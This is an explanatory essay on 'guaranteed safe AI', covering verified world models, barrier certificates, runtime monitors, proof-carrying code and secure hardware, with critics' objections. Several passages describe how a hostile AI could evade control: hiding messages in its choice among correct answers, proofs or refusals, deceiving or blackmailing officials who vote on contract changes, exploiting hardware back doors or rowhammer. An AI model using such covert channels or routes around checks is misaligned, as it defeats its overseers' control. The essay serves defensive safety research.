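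An artefact needs checking only once, and the check can take weeks. Afterwards the AI makes no further decisions, whereas an AI behind a gatekeeper continues to make them. The operator loses the AI's ability to respond to surprises. If a storm damages the grid in a way nobody foresaw, the verified scheduling program will keep running as written, even if the AI that wrote it could have found a better response.

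Dalrymple's artefacts may contain neural networks, as long as each is small and does a single job. A huge network would help to develop the artefacts. Small networks are more practical to verify. The competition's networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, for instance, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which a language model writes the weights of a small network from a specification. A certificate then states for which inputs, and in which computer arithmetic, the network is exact. Naming the arithmetic guards against mismatches between the idealised and deployed networks, which can make a sound verifier's results misleading. A network can still be certified if its specification is wrong, and the paper warns that this would happen with one built on an outdated tax schedule.

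Physical products can be artefacts too. One of Dalrymple's examples is an automated factory that makes protective masks to help defend against biological attacks. The proof would show that the factory's robots make only masks, and not, for example, drones. He considers this a much narrower question than whether a particular genetic sequence is a virus, although the verifier still needs an accurate model of the factory.

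Containment matters as much as the proof, because a check is useless if the AI system can get round it. Older proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI limited the channels through which it could act. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish their approach from these because it relies on verifying the output, but that gives no protection if something else leaves the box unverified. Dalrymple considers containment easy compared with getting useful work out of a system that is too dangerous to talk to. He expects AI companies to reach the necessary security within a few years, because they have to protect themselves from espionage anyway. He thinks a container could then hold a superintelligent system for at least 20 or 30 years, though nobody can yet test that forecast.

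### Answers that leave no choice

An AI system can use even a correct answer for its own purposes if it has several correct answers to choose from. If it is asked for a prime factor of 91, it can reply 7 or 13, and an accomplice who knows the code can read a message in the choice. If it is asked for the smallest prime factor, it can only reply 7 or decline to answer.

The difference is easy to measure. If *N* answers are acceptable and the AI may also decline, its reply carries at most

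log₂(*N* + 1)

bits of information. That is about 1.6 bits for the question with two answers and exactly 1 bit for the question with one. For a program with 100 places where either of two instructions would do, it is about 100 bits, enough for a short hidden message. Ammann therefore argued in January 2025 that the verifier should confirm that a solution is unique as well as correct. Its author could then only supply the answer or withhold it.

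Few practical problems have a single solution, so people have to add criteria until only one solution qualifies. Dalrymple's example in The Cognitive Revolution was a mask that has to meet requirements for cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would meet them, and a hostile designer could engrave a hidden message on one of them. The specification would therefore include a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape and then the most uniform curvature. Nobody needs to value these qualities for their own sake, because their purpose is to ensure that exactly one design ranks first.

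Requiring uniqueness makes the proof much harder. One division is enough to show that 7 is a factor of 91, but the prover also has to rule out 2, 3 and 5 to show that it is the smallest prime factor. To prove that the mask's design is unique, the prover has to rule out every other possible design.

The AI system could also hide information in its choice of proof, because most true statements have many proofs. To limit the system to one bit per question, the proof checker has to release its verdict and the answer but withhold the proof. This conflicts with the top level of the coalition's verifier scale, which requires a proof that people can read. The bits also add up, so a system that may decline any of 1,000 questions can send up to 1,000 bits through its pattern of refusals.

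Uniqueness also does not protect people from a badly chosen question. If the specification fails to exclude a toxic fibre, and the best mask by the stated criteria contains one, then honest and hostile AI systems will both deliver that mask. Uniqueness does prevent a hostile system from searching among the acceptable answers for one that exploits the omission.

Where uniqueness isn't achievable, Ammann suggested the weaker requirement of an upper limit on the entropy of the AI system's choice, which is the amount of information the choice can carry. A limit of 20 bits is too small for a long message, but it still lets the system choose among about a million acceptable designs. If one of them has a dangerous flaw that the specification doesn't cover, a random pick would almost certainly miss it, while a hostile system could choose it deliberately. The entropy limit therefore works well against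 smuggled messages but much less well against gaps in the specification.

In early 2025 a sceptic asked Ammann how much work people could hand over on these terms. Dalrymple guessed in the 2026 interview that tasks for which people could write a specification with a unique solution generate around 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. He gave no calculation, and the figure assumes that people have had time to write the specifications. It applies only to the strictest arrangement, in which people assume that the AI system is both superintelligent and hostile. GS AI as a whole could do more, because a verified program can be useful even if a million other programs would have met the same specification. Dalrymple called the share large but far below what unrestricted AI could offer, which gives anyone who trusts their AI system a strong reason to use it without the restriction.

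## Guarantees from explicit world models

Verifying a power grid schedule or a mask design requires a mathematical description of the part of the world that the schedule or mask will affect. Proponents of explicit world models want people to be able to read and correct that description. Dalrymple has worked on a design for this approach since 2022.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

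Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published the first version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. The name comes from Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* that people should entrust important tasks to AI systems working under human guidance within an open structure, rather than to a single opaque agent. Dalrymple wanted such a structure to get humanity through the "acute risk period", the years in which one badly built AI system could cause a catastrophe.

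In his design, AI systems draft pieces of a formal model of the world, and people review each piece much as programmers review one another's code. Some of the AI systems search for events the model allows but an expert would find astonishing. Each such event points to a mistake in the model or to something the expert overlooked. Other AI systems help people write down what they want, then search for outcomes that meet every stated requirement but people would hate. A learning algorithm trains a policy inside the model, and a verifier looks for the worst that could happen under that policy. AI systems suggest where the verifier should look, but a bad suggestion can only slow the search, not change its result. Finally, a program picks a compromise among the candidate policies, and representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy it.

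The model would have been enormous. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, likened it to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and expected people to check it line by line. Dalrymple thought it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The model would cover several scales but use the finest ones only where they matter. For a robot in a room, it would include chemistry only if the robot was running a chemistry experiment.

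The plan depended on several hypotheses, including that existing science can supply an accurate enough model. davidad expected that any false hypothesis would become apparent before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if scientists fail to build the model, but much less plausible if they finish one with an error that nobody notices.

By 2024 Dalrymple had narrowed the plan. Under Safeguarded AI, each application gets its own model. The early applications should be areas that scientists already understand, can measure, and can predict without knowing the starting conditions in extreme detail. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts, as in a power grid. Engineers and AI assistants write the model, and teams of people audit it. The people affected agree on a limit, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system proposes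 a policy along with a certificate that the policy respects the limit, and the gatekeeper lets the policy run only if the certificate passes. Dalrymple called the audited model the "root of trust" because the gatekeeper's check assumes the model is correct.

### What a model can leave open

A model that had to predict everything exactly would always be wrong. Ammann, replying to critics of GS AI in January 2025, gave the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. Such a claim can easily be true, and it is enough to prove that the water in a tank will not boil.

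A model of this kind is a sound overapproximation only if it meets a condition that Dalrymple and colleagues state formally in a footnote. Whenever a description in the model fits the real system's current state, the model must allow a move from that description to one that fits the next state, whichever state the system moves to. If this holds for every single step, it also holds for any number of steps in a row, because each step starts from a description that still fits. A proof that no path in the model leads to danger then applies to every path the real system can take.

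Designers can use probabilities to express some of their uncertainty, such as how often a valve sticks when the manufacturer has tested thousands of them. They have no comparably reliable figure for how often operators will override an alarm next year, and inventing one would undermine the proof. For such cases a model can use nondeterminism, which means listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, because a readable model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

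Imprecise probability combines the two methods. The model contains a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.1 to 0.4, and a guarantee has to hold for the least favourable one. Kolly and Segerie give the example of share prices, where a standard formula describes ordinary days but a model also has to allow for crashes of unknown probability. They add that the approach helps only with dangers somebody has thought of.

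A verifier needs probabilities as well as a list of possibilities. All the air in a room could, by chance, gather in one corner, so a verifier that had to guard against every possibility would reject any policy that puts a person in a room. Probabilities let the verifier treat such an event as negligible. A reader who summarised the plan in a comment on davidad's post thought that much of the work lay in finding a set of probabilities narrow enough for some useful policy to pass, but wide enough for every harmful plan to fail under at least one member of the set.

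With such sets, joining the same parts in a different order can also produce a different model, which cannot happen with ordinary probability. Suppose a model contains a coin toss and a guess by a person about whom the designers know nothing. The chance of a correct guess is exactly one half if the person guesses before the toss, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 if the person guesses afterwards, because they may have seen the coin. Dalrymple included this dependence on order among the open questions for his programme's theorists.

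### A certificate for a rising temperature

The certificates that Dalrymple lists for Safeguarded AI include barrier certificates and supermartingales. A simple version uses a function *V* that gives every state of the system a number, rather like a danger score. The function must meet three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of *V* after one step is no higher than its present value, whichever of the model's probabilities applies.

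The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most *V*(start), the value of *V* in the starting state.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler starts with *V*(start) pounds, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching one pound. Because no game is favourable, the gambler's average holding never exceeds *V*(start). If the gambler reaches one pound with probability *p*, those cases contribute at least *p* pounds to the average, so *p* cannot exceed *V*(start).

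Take a machine whose temperature is 20 steps below its limit. In the model, the temperature rises by one step with a probability of at most 0.4 and otherwise falls by one. An AI system proposes

*V* = 1.5^(−*d*),

where *d* is the number of steps left to the limit. This is always positive, and it equals 1 at the limit, where *d* is 0. A rise in temperature multiplies *V* by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the expected value after one step is at most

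0.4 × 1.5*V* + 0.6 × *V*/1.5 = 0.6*V* + 0.4*V* = *V*.

All three conditions hold, so the probability that the machine ever reaches its limit is at most 1.5^(−20), or about 0.0003. The checker needs only a line of arithmetic, yet the bound holds for an unlimited period. It also holds if the machine's chance of heating up varies from step to step, as long as that chance never exceeds 0.4.

Now suppose that dust has clogged a filter and the true probability of a rise is 0.45. The chance of ever reaching the limit is then about 0.018, sixty times the certified figure. The certificate still passes the check because every line of the proof is correct for the model, so the operator can't learn about the clogged filter from the proof.

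Engineers can protect themselves by making the model more cautious, with a different *V* to match. This soon becomes expensive:

| Highest probability of a rise that the model allows | Best bound on the probability of ever reaching the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

The last bound is sound but rules nothing out, because a temperature that is as likely to rise as to fall will eventually reach the limit.

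No one could write a suitable *V* for a power grid by hand. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, proposed training neural networks to serve as certificates in a new version of Dalrymple's thesis, published in May 2026. But because quantities such as voltage are continuous, the checker has to confirm the three conditions for infinitely many states at once, which brings back some of the difficulty of verifying neural networks.

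Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also explores a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation, in case AI systems cannot find enough such proofs. The checker confirms that the calculation followed its rules and took its random numbers from a public source, so an AI system cannot choose numbers that suit it. Even a correctly calculated estimate can still be far from the truth.

### Proofs instead of predictions

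In his 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. No model can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but one might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. Similarly, the function *V* in the machine's certificate bounds how many histories can end badly without predicting any of them. A simulator would need an exact probability for each step and would produce one possible history at a time.

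Earlier accounts of the plan encouraged the mistake. Kolly and Segerie summarised it as building a detailed world simulation, and davidad's design included a "verified simulator" to supply worst cases for training the policy. An AI system that learns by trial and error does need an environment to practise in, but errors in that environment do not weaken the guarantee as long as the verifier checks the finished policy against the world model.

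Neural networks can also help with the reasoning. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are short but extremely hard to solve. Dalrymple pointed out that if a network produces a candidate solution, a checker can measure how far that solution departs from the equations, so nobody has to trust the network. Some flows amplify small errors, so a small departure does not always mean that the solution is nearly right. The proof therefore also has to bound the amplification.

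Dalrymple thinks people can build adequate models mainly because good scientific theories are simple. A superintelligent system's designs, and its proofs about them, might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but the underlying assumptions would still be scientific laws. He imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing these laws with AI assistance. He believes science already has essentially the right answers at the scale of critical infrastructure, though not always in a form that computers can use efficiently.

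This argument is stronger for general laws than for facts about particular machines. The laws of heat are simple and well tested, but they do not imply that this machine's temperature rises with a probability of at most 0.4. That probability depends on the machine's filter, its fan and the room it stands in. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in biology, where the toxicity of a molecule depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Somebody has to measure such facts and repeat the measurements when the facts change.

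### Assumptions and guarantees across scales

Engineers can derive some of these figures instead of measuring them. They might use a finer model of the machine to prove that a rise has a probability of at most 0.4 provided that the fan is turning, the filter is clean and the room is below 25 degrees. They can then use 0.4 in the coarse model without describing the airflow there. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Dalrymple expects to connect proofs at different scales. It works like the preconditions and postconditions of a program, except that some of the assumptions are physical facts that people have to check.

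The assumptions can even be circular. Suppose a cooling plant keeps its water below 20 degrees as long as a data centre gives off no more than 100 kilowatts of heat, and the data centre stays within 100 kilowatts as long as the water is below 20 degrees. Both limits will always hold if they hold at the start and if each guarantee covers the next moment whenever the other limit has held so far. If either limit ever failed, there would be a first moment of failure. But both limits would have held until then, so both guarantees would still apply and neither limit could fail.

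Dalrymple also mentioned port-Hamiltonian methods, which track the energy that flows between the parts of a physical system. A 42-kilowatt heater cannot raise the average temperature of 1,000 kilograms of water by more than about 0.6 degrees a minute, however the water moves. A proof about the average temperature can use that limit and leave out the currents, but a proof about the hottest spot in the tank has to account for them.

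### Monitors and backup controllers

A proof that assumes a clean filter cannot detect a dirty one, so a runtime monitor is needed to compare the machine's behaviour with the model. During ordinary operation, a monitor needs about 1,000 steps to distinguish a 0.45 probability of a temperature rise from a 0.40 probability, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. It can detect a run that is heading for the limit sooner. At a probability of 0.45, the runs that reach the limit take 200 steps on average. For rises to outnumber falls by 20 in 200 steps, the temperature has to rise 110 times and fall 90 times. It therefore rises in 55 per cent of the steps, whereas the model allows a probability of 40 per cent at most, and a well-designed monitor could raise the alarm before the temperature reached the limit.

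An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state. Dalrymple's programme allows the backup to perform worse at the task, because its guarantee must hold in a wider range of situations.

Ammann described a black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier looks only a step or two ahead and checks that the backup could still rescue the system. It doesn't have to prove that the AI controller's policy is safe. Suppose the machine's backup takes up to five steps to start cooling, and the temperature never rises by more than one step at a time. The backup can then rescue the machine from any temperature at least six steps below the limit. The AI controller may stay in charge while the temperature is at least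 seven steps below, since one more rise still leaves six, and the backup takes over at six.

This guarantee rests on the maximum rate of heating and the backup's delay, which engineers can measure and to which they can add a margin. It does not rely on the figure of 0.4, so the clogged filter cannot invalidate it unless the clog also slows the backup or speeds up the heating. The arrangement reduces performance, because the backup will sometimes take over when the machine would have cooled down anyway. It also requires a safe state within reach, such as a cooled machine, so it would not work for a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, which nobody can recall.

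A short time horizon makes the proof less dependent on the model. A temperature that starts 20 steps below the limit cannot reach it within 19 steps, whatever the probabilities. Over 100 steps, its chance of reaching the limit is at most 4.6 per cent even if the probability of a rise is 0.5, the value at which the bound for unlimited time became vacuous. An operator who keeps renewing a short guarantee can therefore use a much cruder model. But the small risks add up unless each new period begins from a comfortably safe state.

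The monitor, the backup and the main controller can each work as designed and still fail together, for example if the monitor raises its alarm with three steps left and the backup needs five. The 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis therefore aims to certify the behaviour of all three as one system.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper, and the workshop's organisers offered him co-authorship. In early 2025 he wrote that he did not believe the core claims of GS AI. He called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound, non-vacuous overapproximations, or could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The machine's table of bounds illustrates the worry. A model of a hospital wide enough to be certainly true may allow so many possible outcomes that no useful policy passes verification.

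Hatfield-Dodds was commenting on Ammann's reply to earlier critics, in which she argued, among other things, that a model often needs only one level of detail. Her example was a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind had trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part to model, with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to compete with human players. But Ammann acknowledged that nobody has proved a bound on the error of this approximation. The example therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, but it doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that a useful model can also be sound.

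Ammann's more persuasive answer was to restrict the claim. She considered GS AI a poor fit for chatbots, and for any problem that depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. Electricity demand often does average out. If each of a million households independently has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, the number of kettles boiling will nearly always be within a few hundred of 10,000. But at half-time in a cup final, many households boil kettles at once, so they are no longer independent. A sound model has to allow for such surges, and the grid needs enough spare capacity to meet them. Operators already plan for this, which supports Ammann's choice of domain.

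This restriction did not satisfy Hatfield-Dodds. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that GS AI is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann had already argued that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI system could do. This is a reasonable case for the research, but the benefit it describes is a more resilient society rather than a guarantee about advanced AI in general.

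Hatfield-Dodds considered runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Ammann describes the monitor as another layer of defence in case the model and the world differ. She has the better argument here. The certificate shows that the machine is safe if a rise has a probability of at most 0.4, and the monitor checks for signs that this condition no longer holds, so neither makes the other redundant. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still counts against the name "guaranteed safe", because an operator who needs the monitor has a proof that covers only the model and must rely on evidence about the machine.

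### What the theorists have delivered

Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed GS AI as vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter found this unfair to a paper less than a year old, when ARIA was already funding projects that could serve as tests. But requests for a demonstration go back to 2022. The reader who summarised davidad's plan argued that if sets of probabilities could separate harmful policies from useful ones, a toy example should show it. The reader reported that Dalrymple agreed and had one on his list. A later commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* regretted that after two years nobody had produced even a version of Super Mario that used the method, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

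In mid-2026 the work on world models was still mostly theory. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that there was nothing yet for outsiders to try, though some people had begun to write software. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the ARIA programme is due to finish, and considered this on schedule. The main theoretical result was to be a thesis of several hundred pages, due in September 2026, on how to combine kinds of mathematical model that had so far been developed separately. Programmers would then turn the mathematics into code so that a computer could check proofs that rely on it.

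The programme's thesis of May 2026 likewise describes aims more than results. Ammann wants a common language for joining differential equations, electronic circuits, random processes and neural networks in one model. She compares the most ambitious form of this language to the relational model that Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL. There has been some progress on combining proofs. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could yield one for the whole. The reading list in the new version of Dalrymple's thesis includes a paper on a closely related question, *Compositionality of Lyapunov Functions via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* by Capucci and Myers (April 2026). Engineers use Lyapunov functions, which are related to *V*, to prove that a system settles down.

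The programme's proof database, Kolm, was public in mid-2026 but at a very early stage. Dalrymple expects the largest proofs to come from huge numbers of AI systems working together, and Kolm should check each piece of their work as they add it. It should also accept proofs that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has already checked. In her thesis, Ammann also sets the goal that the database should refuse any new entry that conflicts with what it already contains. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she expects human effort to shift to the specifications and assumptions, where an error would do the most harm.

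Applications to physical systems are also at an early stage. ARIA, which now lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser, funds a team called SAILS that studies how AI could safely improve pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme starts with cybersecurity, where the models are simpler, and is meant to extend to power grids and medical devices as the tools mature. For epidemics, the climate and the economy, where scientists disagree about causes, Ammann's thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. Such a check could expose contradictions in scientists' assumptions, but it would not bound the probability of harm, because a consistent model can still be false.

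## Guarantees from proof-carrying code and secure hardware

A gatekeeper can protect a power grid only if the power stations reject every command that has not passed through it. Proponents of secure hardware want to enforce this with chips that cannot run a program or carry out a command without a valid proof. The software half of this idea, proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s.

### Code that carries its own proof

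George Necula, who set out proof-carrying code in his doctoral thesis of 1998, wanted computers to be able to run a stranger's program safely. A digital signature shows who wrote a program but not what it will do. The computer that runs it, called the host, could check every memory access as it happens, but this slows the program down. Necula's method leaves most of the work to the stranger, called the producer:

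1. The host publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only from a certain table with 100 entries.
2. The producer writes a program and proves that it obeys the rule.
3. The host receives both and works out, from the code itself, which statement has to be true for the program to obey the rule.
4. A small proof checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement, and the host then runs the program at full speed.

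Suppose the program takes a whole number *i* and returns entry *i* of the table, whose entries are numbered 0 to 99. If the program stops whenever *i* is out of range, the host derives the statement that every number from 0 to 99 lies between 0 and 99, which is trivial to prove. If someone deletes the range test before the program reaches the host, the host instead derives the statement that every whole number lies between 0 and 99, which is false and so has no valid proof. An attacker could swap in another program with its own valid proof, but that program would obey the rule too. The host therefore doesn't have to trust the producer or the network.

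The host does have to trust its own description of the computer. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, reviewed attacks on the safety rule, the model of memory, the simplified picture of the processor and the logic of the proofs. If the real machine can do something the proof doesn't cover, an attacker may be able to use that behaviour to compute. Suppose the host's model assumes the program reads four bytes at a time, but the processor reads eight. Entry 99 occupies the last four bytes of the table, so reading it also reveals the four bytes after the table, even though every step of the proof is valid.

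### From programs to physical devices

Early proof-carrying code dealt with modest properties, such as type safety, meaning that a program never treats one kind of data as another. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed much more ambitious rules, because they expected AI systems to find proofs too complex for people. They also extended the idea from programs to machines.

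Their general term, *provably compliant system*, covers any combination of hardware, software and people that provably meets a formal specification. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before a physical action. It resembles the "smart contracts" that control payments on a blockchain, but it can control drones, robots or factories. *Provably compliant hardware* is a device governed by such a contract. A compliant graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, would execute only proof-carrying code that meets its specification, and software could not bypass this restriction.

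*Meta-contracts* are rules for creating and changing contracts. One might set a voting procedure, and another might require every contract to obey local law. At the top, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values. These upper levels are an obvious target. If any five of nine officials can vote to change a drone's rule, an AI system could try to deceive or blackmail five of them instead of defeating the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be good at this, and give it as a reason not to leave dangerous decisions to small groups.

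They would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

### One order to a drone

These parts could work together in a delivery drone that must stay at least 50 metres from every building. An untrusted AI system plans the flights. A secure chip between the AI and the motors holds the rule, a map, a model of how the drone flies, a proof checker and a secret key. The motors respond only to orders signed with that key.

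The AI system asks to fly in a straight line to a customer 400 metres east and 300 metres north of the depot. A slender tower stands 200 metres east and 250 metres north. The accompanying proof first calculates how close the line comes to the tower:

|3 × 200 − 4 × 250| / 5 = 80 metres.

In the chip's model, wind can push the drone at most 20 metres off course, which leaves at least 60 metres. The chip itself computes the statement that must be proved, checks the proof and signs the order, and the drone takes off.

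Now suppose the AI system requests a shortcut that passes 60 metres from the tower. The wind could reduce this distance to 40 metres, so no valid proof exists. The chip withholds its signature and the drone stays on the ground. The result is the same even if the AI system tries again a million times or sends a proof a billion steps long.

An attacker could also try to steal the key that a drone needs to fly. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensitive devices to carry sensors for changes in temperature, pressure, radiation and electric fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its keys (zeroisation), so a drone will not fly after a thief opens its casing. But erasing the key in mid-air would make the drone fall unless it had a separate way to land. They also warn that self-disabling devices invite sabotage, since anyone who can set off the sensors can ground the fleet.

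### A defence that ignores intelligence

Most defences weaken as the attacker becomes more capable, but Tegmark and Omohundro want one that does not. A sound proof checker accepts only true statements, so no AI system can get it to accept a falsehood. Similarly, if the laws of physics prevent a machine's motors from turning without a signature, no AI system can turn them without one. Neither argument depends on how intelligent the system is, so both apply equally to a superintelligent one. In a talk in December 2023, Tegmark said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against such an opponent, and that the harm has to be physically impossible.

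This argument is valid, and it is the best reason to prefer proofs to tests. Its premises, however, contain four assumptions about the world:

- *The rule is right.* A rule about buildings does not protect people on the ground, and it ignores what is in the parcel.
- *The model of the device is right.* If a gust pushes the drone 35 metres off course instead of 20, the approved route brings it within 45 metres of the tower.
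- *The device matches the model.* If the manufacturer has left a test socket through which the motors accept unsigned orders, the signature no longer matters.
- *No unguarded route leads to the same harm.* An AI system that cannot misuse this drone may find an older one without the chip.

Tegmark and Omohundro give an example of how little protection a correctly working lock can provide. They write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that no missile could fly without the correct code might have been flawless, but it would not have stopped someone who guessed the code.

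A more capable AI system is better at finding the test socket, although it is no better at proving a false claim, such as that 40 is more than 50.

### The claim to be the only path

The subtitle of *Provably safe systems* calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro base part of this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find.

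The first step is correct for a computer that the axioms describe exactly, because someone could in principle check every state and would either find a violation or complete a list that amounts to a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states (about 10²⁴⁶⁶), which is too many to check. A proof may exist that nobody will ever find, so a failed search for one does not show that a system is unsafe. A violation may also exist that no AI system will ever find.

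We can conclude even less about a drone from the theorem, because the axioms describe a deliberately cautious model. If gusts near the tower never exceed 5 metres, the shortcut is safe and lacks a proof only because the model allows for gusts of 20 metres.

Their other argument, which does not depend on Gödel, distinguishes a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to believe that it is. A clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, but cannot fake a valid proof. They therefore think proofs are worth great expense, and ask whether people would pay $1 trillion or even $50 trillion to survive, given annual world output of about $105 trillion. This is a strong case for using proofs wherever they are available, but proofs are not sufficient, because the evidence that the chip matches its model is not itself a proof and an adversary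 can fake it.

In January 2025 Omohundro stated the claim more cautiously, writing that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". The history of software security makes this plausible, but "very likely" does not rule out making a system safe by other means.

### Attacks through physical memory

Researchers have repeatedly broken into computers whose software obeyed every rule. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes a program written to attack the Java virtual machine, which runs untrusted code after checking that it cannot confuse one type of data with another. The program met this condition and passed the check. It then filled the memory with references to objects, arranged so that if a single bit changed by accident, a reference would probably point to an object of the wrong type. The program could then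 use any number as a memory address and write to that location.

A one-bit error in the program's data let an attacker take control of commercial virtual machines from Sun and IBM about 70 per cent of the time. If each error had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who could keep trying would succeed within three errors about 97 per cent of the time. Such errors happen naturally, and an attacker with physical access to the computer can cause them by heating the memory chips with a lamp. Govindavajhala and Appel pointed out that the technique also works against proof-carrying code, and is especially relevant to tamper-resistant computers in the hands of their users. The type check was correct, but it assumed that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

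Later attacks corrupted memory using software alone. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses one of them, "rowhammer", as an argument against relying on proofs. A program accesses the memory cells on either side of a protected cell so rapidly that electrical interference changes the cell between them. The program never writes to that cell, so a proof that it cannot do so remains correct even though the cell's contents change.

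Omohundro wrote that proofs about software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels, and that physical attacks require a model of the device as well. Rowhammer blurs this distinction because it uses only permitted digital operations but has a physical effect. An AI system could carry it out through its own program, without any other access to the hardware.

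Once engineers know about such an effect, they can add it to the model, for example by limiting how often a program may access neighbouring cells and requiring a proof that it respects the limit. This works well against attackers who reuse known methods, but less well against the adversary that worries Tegmark and Omohundro, which might discover a new effect and need to exploit it only once.

### Dickson's objections

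Computer scientists argued about the gap between proofs and machines long before anyone applied the argument to AI safety. In 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* argues that proving the system's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because a program can do exactly what its designers specified even if they forgot about the moon. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, revisits a philosopher's 1988 critique of program verification. He accepts that people who verify software usually assume that the hardware works and that nobody can break the encryption. He writes that each such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a formal proof.

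Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applied this old objection to GS AI. He discussed the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

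Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that science has no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Even with such rules, a verifier would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google, for example, needed 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) to store a map of one-millionth of a human brain. He did not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. AI might help with proofs, but the main difficulty is modelling, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours.

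Tegmark cites rising success rates, such as an increase from 68 to 96 per cent in a year for one kind of automatic verification. These gains fit this division because they reflect progress in proving, not in modelling.

Omohundro replied that people do know the relevant laws of physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Those laws hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, some ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond, as long as no black hole or similar object is nearby. Another participant objected that engineers do not derive their working models from those laws. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers measure such things and then add large safety margins for whatever they have missed.

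The memory attacks support the objector. Chip designers knew the laws of electromagnetism that made both attacks possible, but had not worked out everything those laws imply for densely packed memory cells.

Omohundro had a better answer, which was that engineers can design a machine that is easy to verify instead of trying to verify an arbitrary one. Chip makers already follow design rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models work. Ammann gave a similar reply about missing data, saying that a model that only sets limits does not need exact starting conditions. A reader of Dickson's essay complained that he had exaggerated what the proponents want. Some of their examples are quite narrow, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in one place. These replies are convincing for a small secure chip, but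 much less so for the wind around a tower, which nobody designed.

Dickson asked how anyone could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The proof may describe a chip with a certain arrangement of transistors, but the actual chip may have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Checking would require the full designs and perhaps taking the machine apart, which a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't do. He concluded that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

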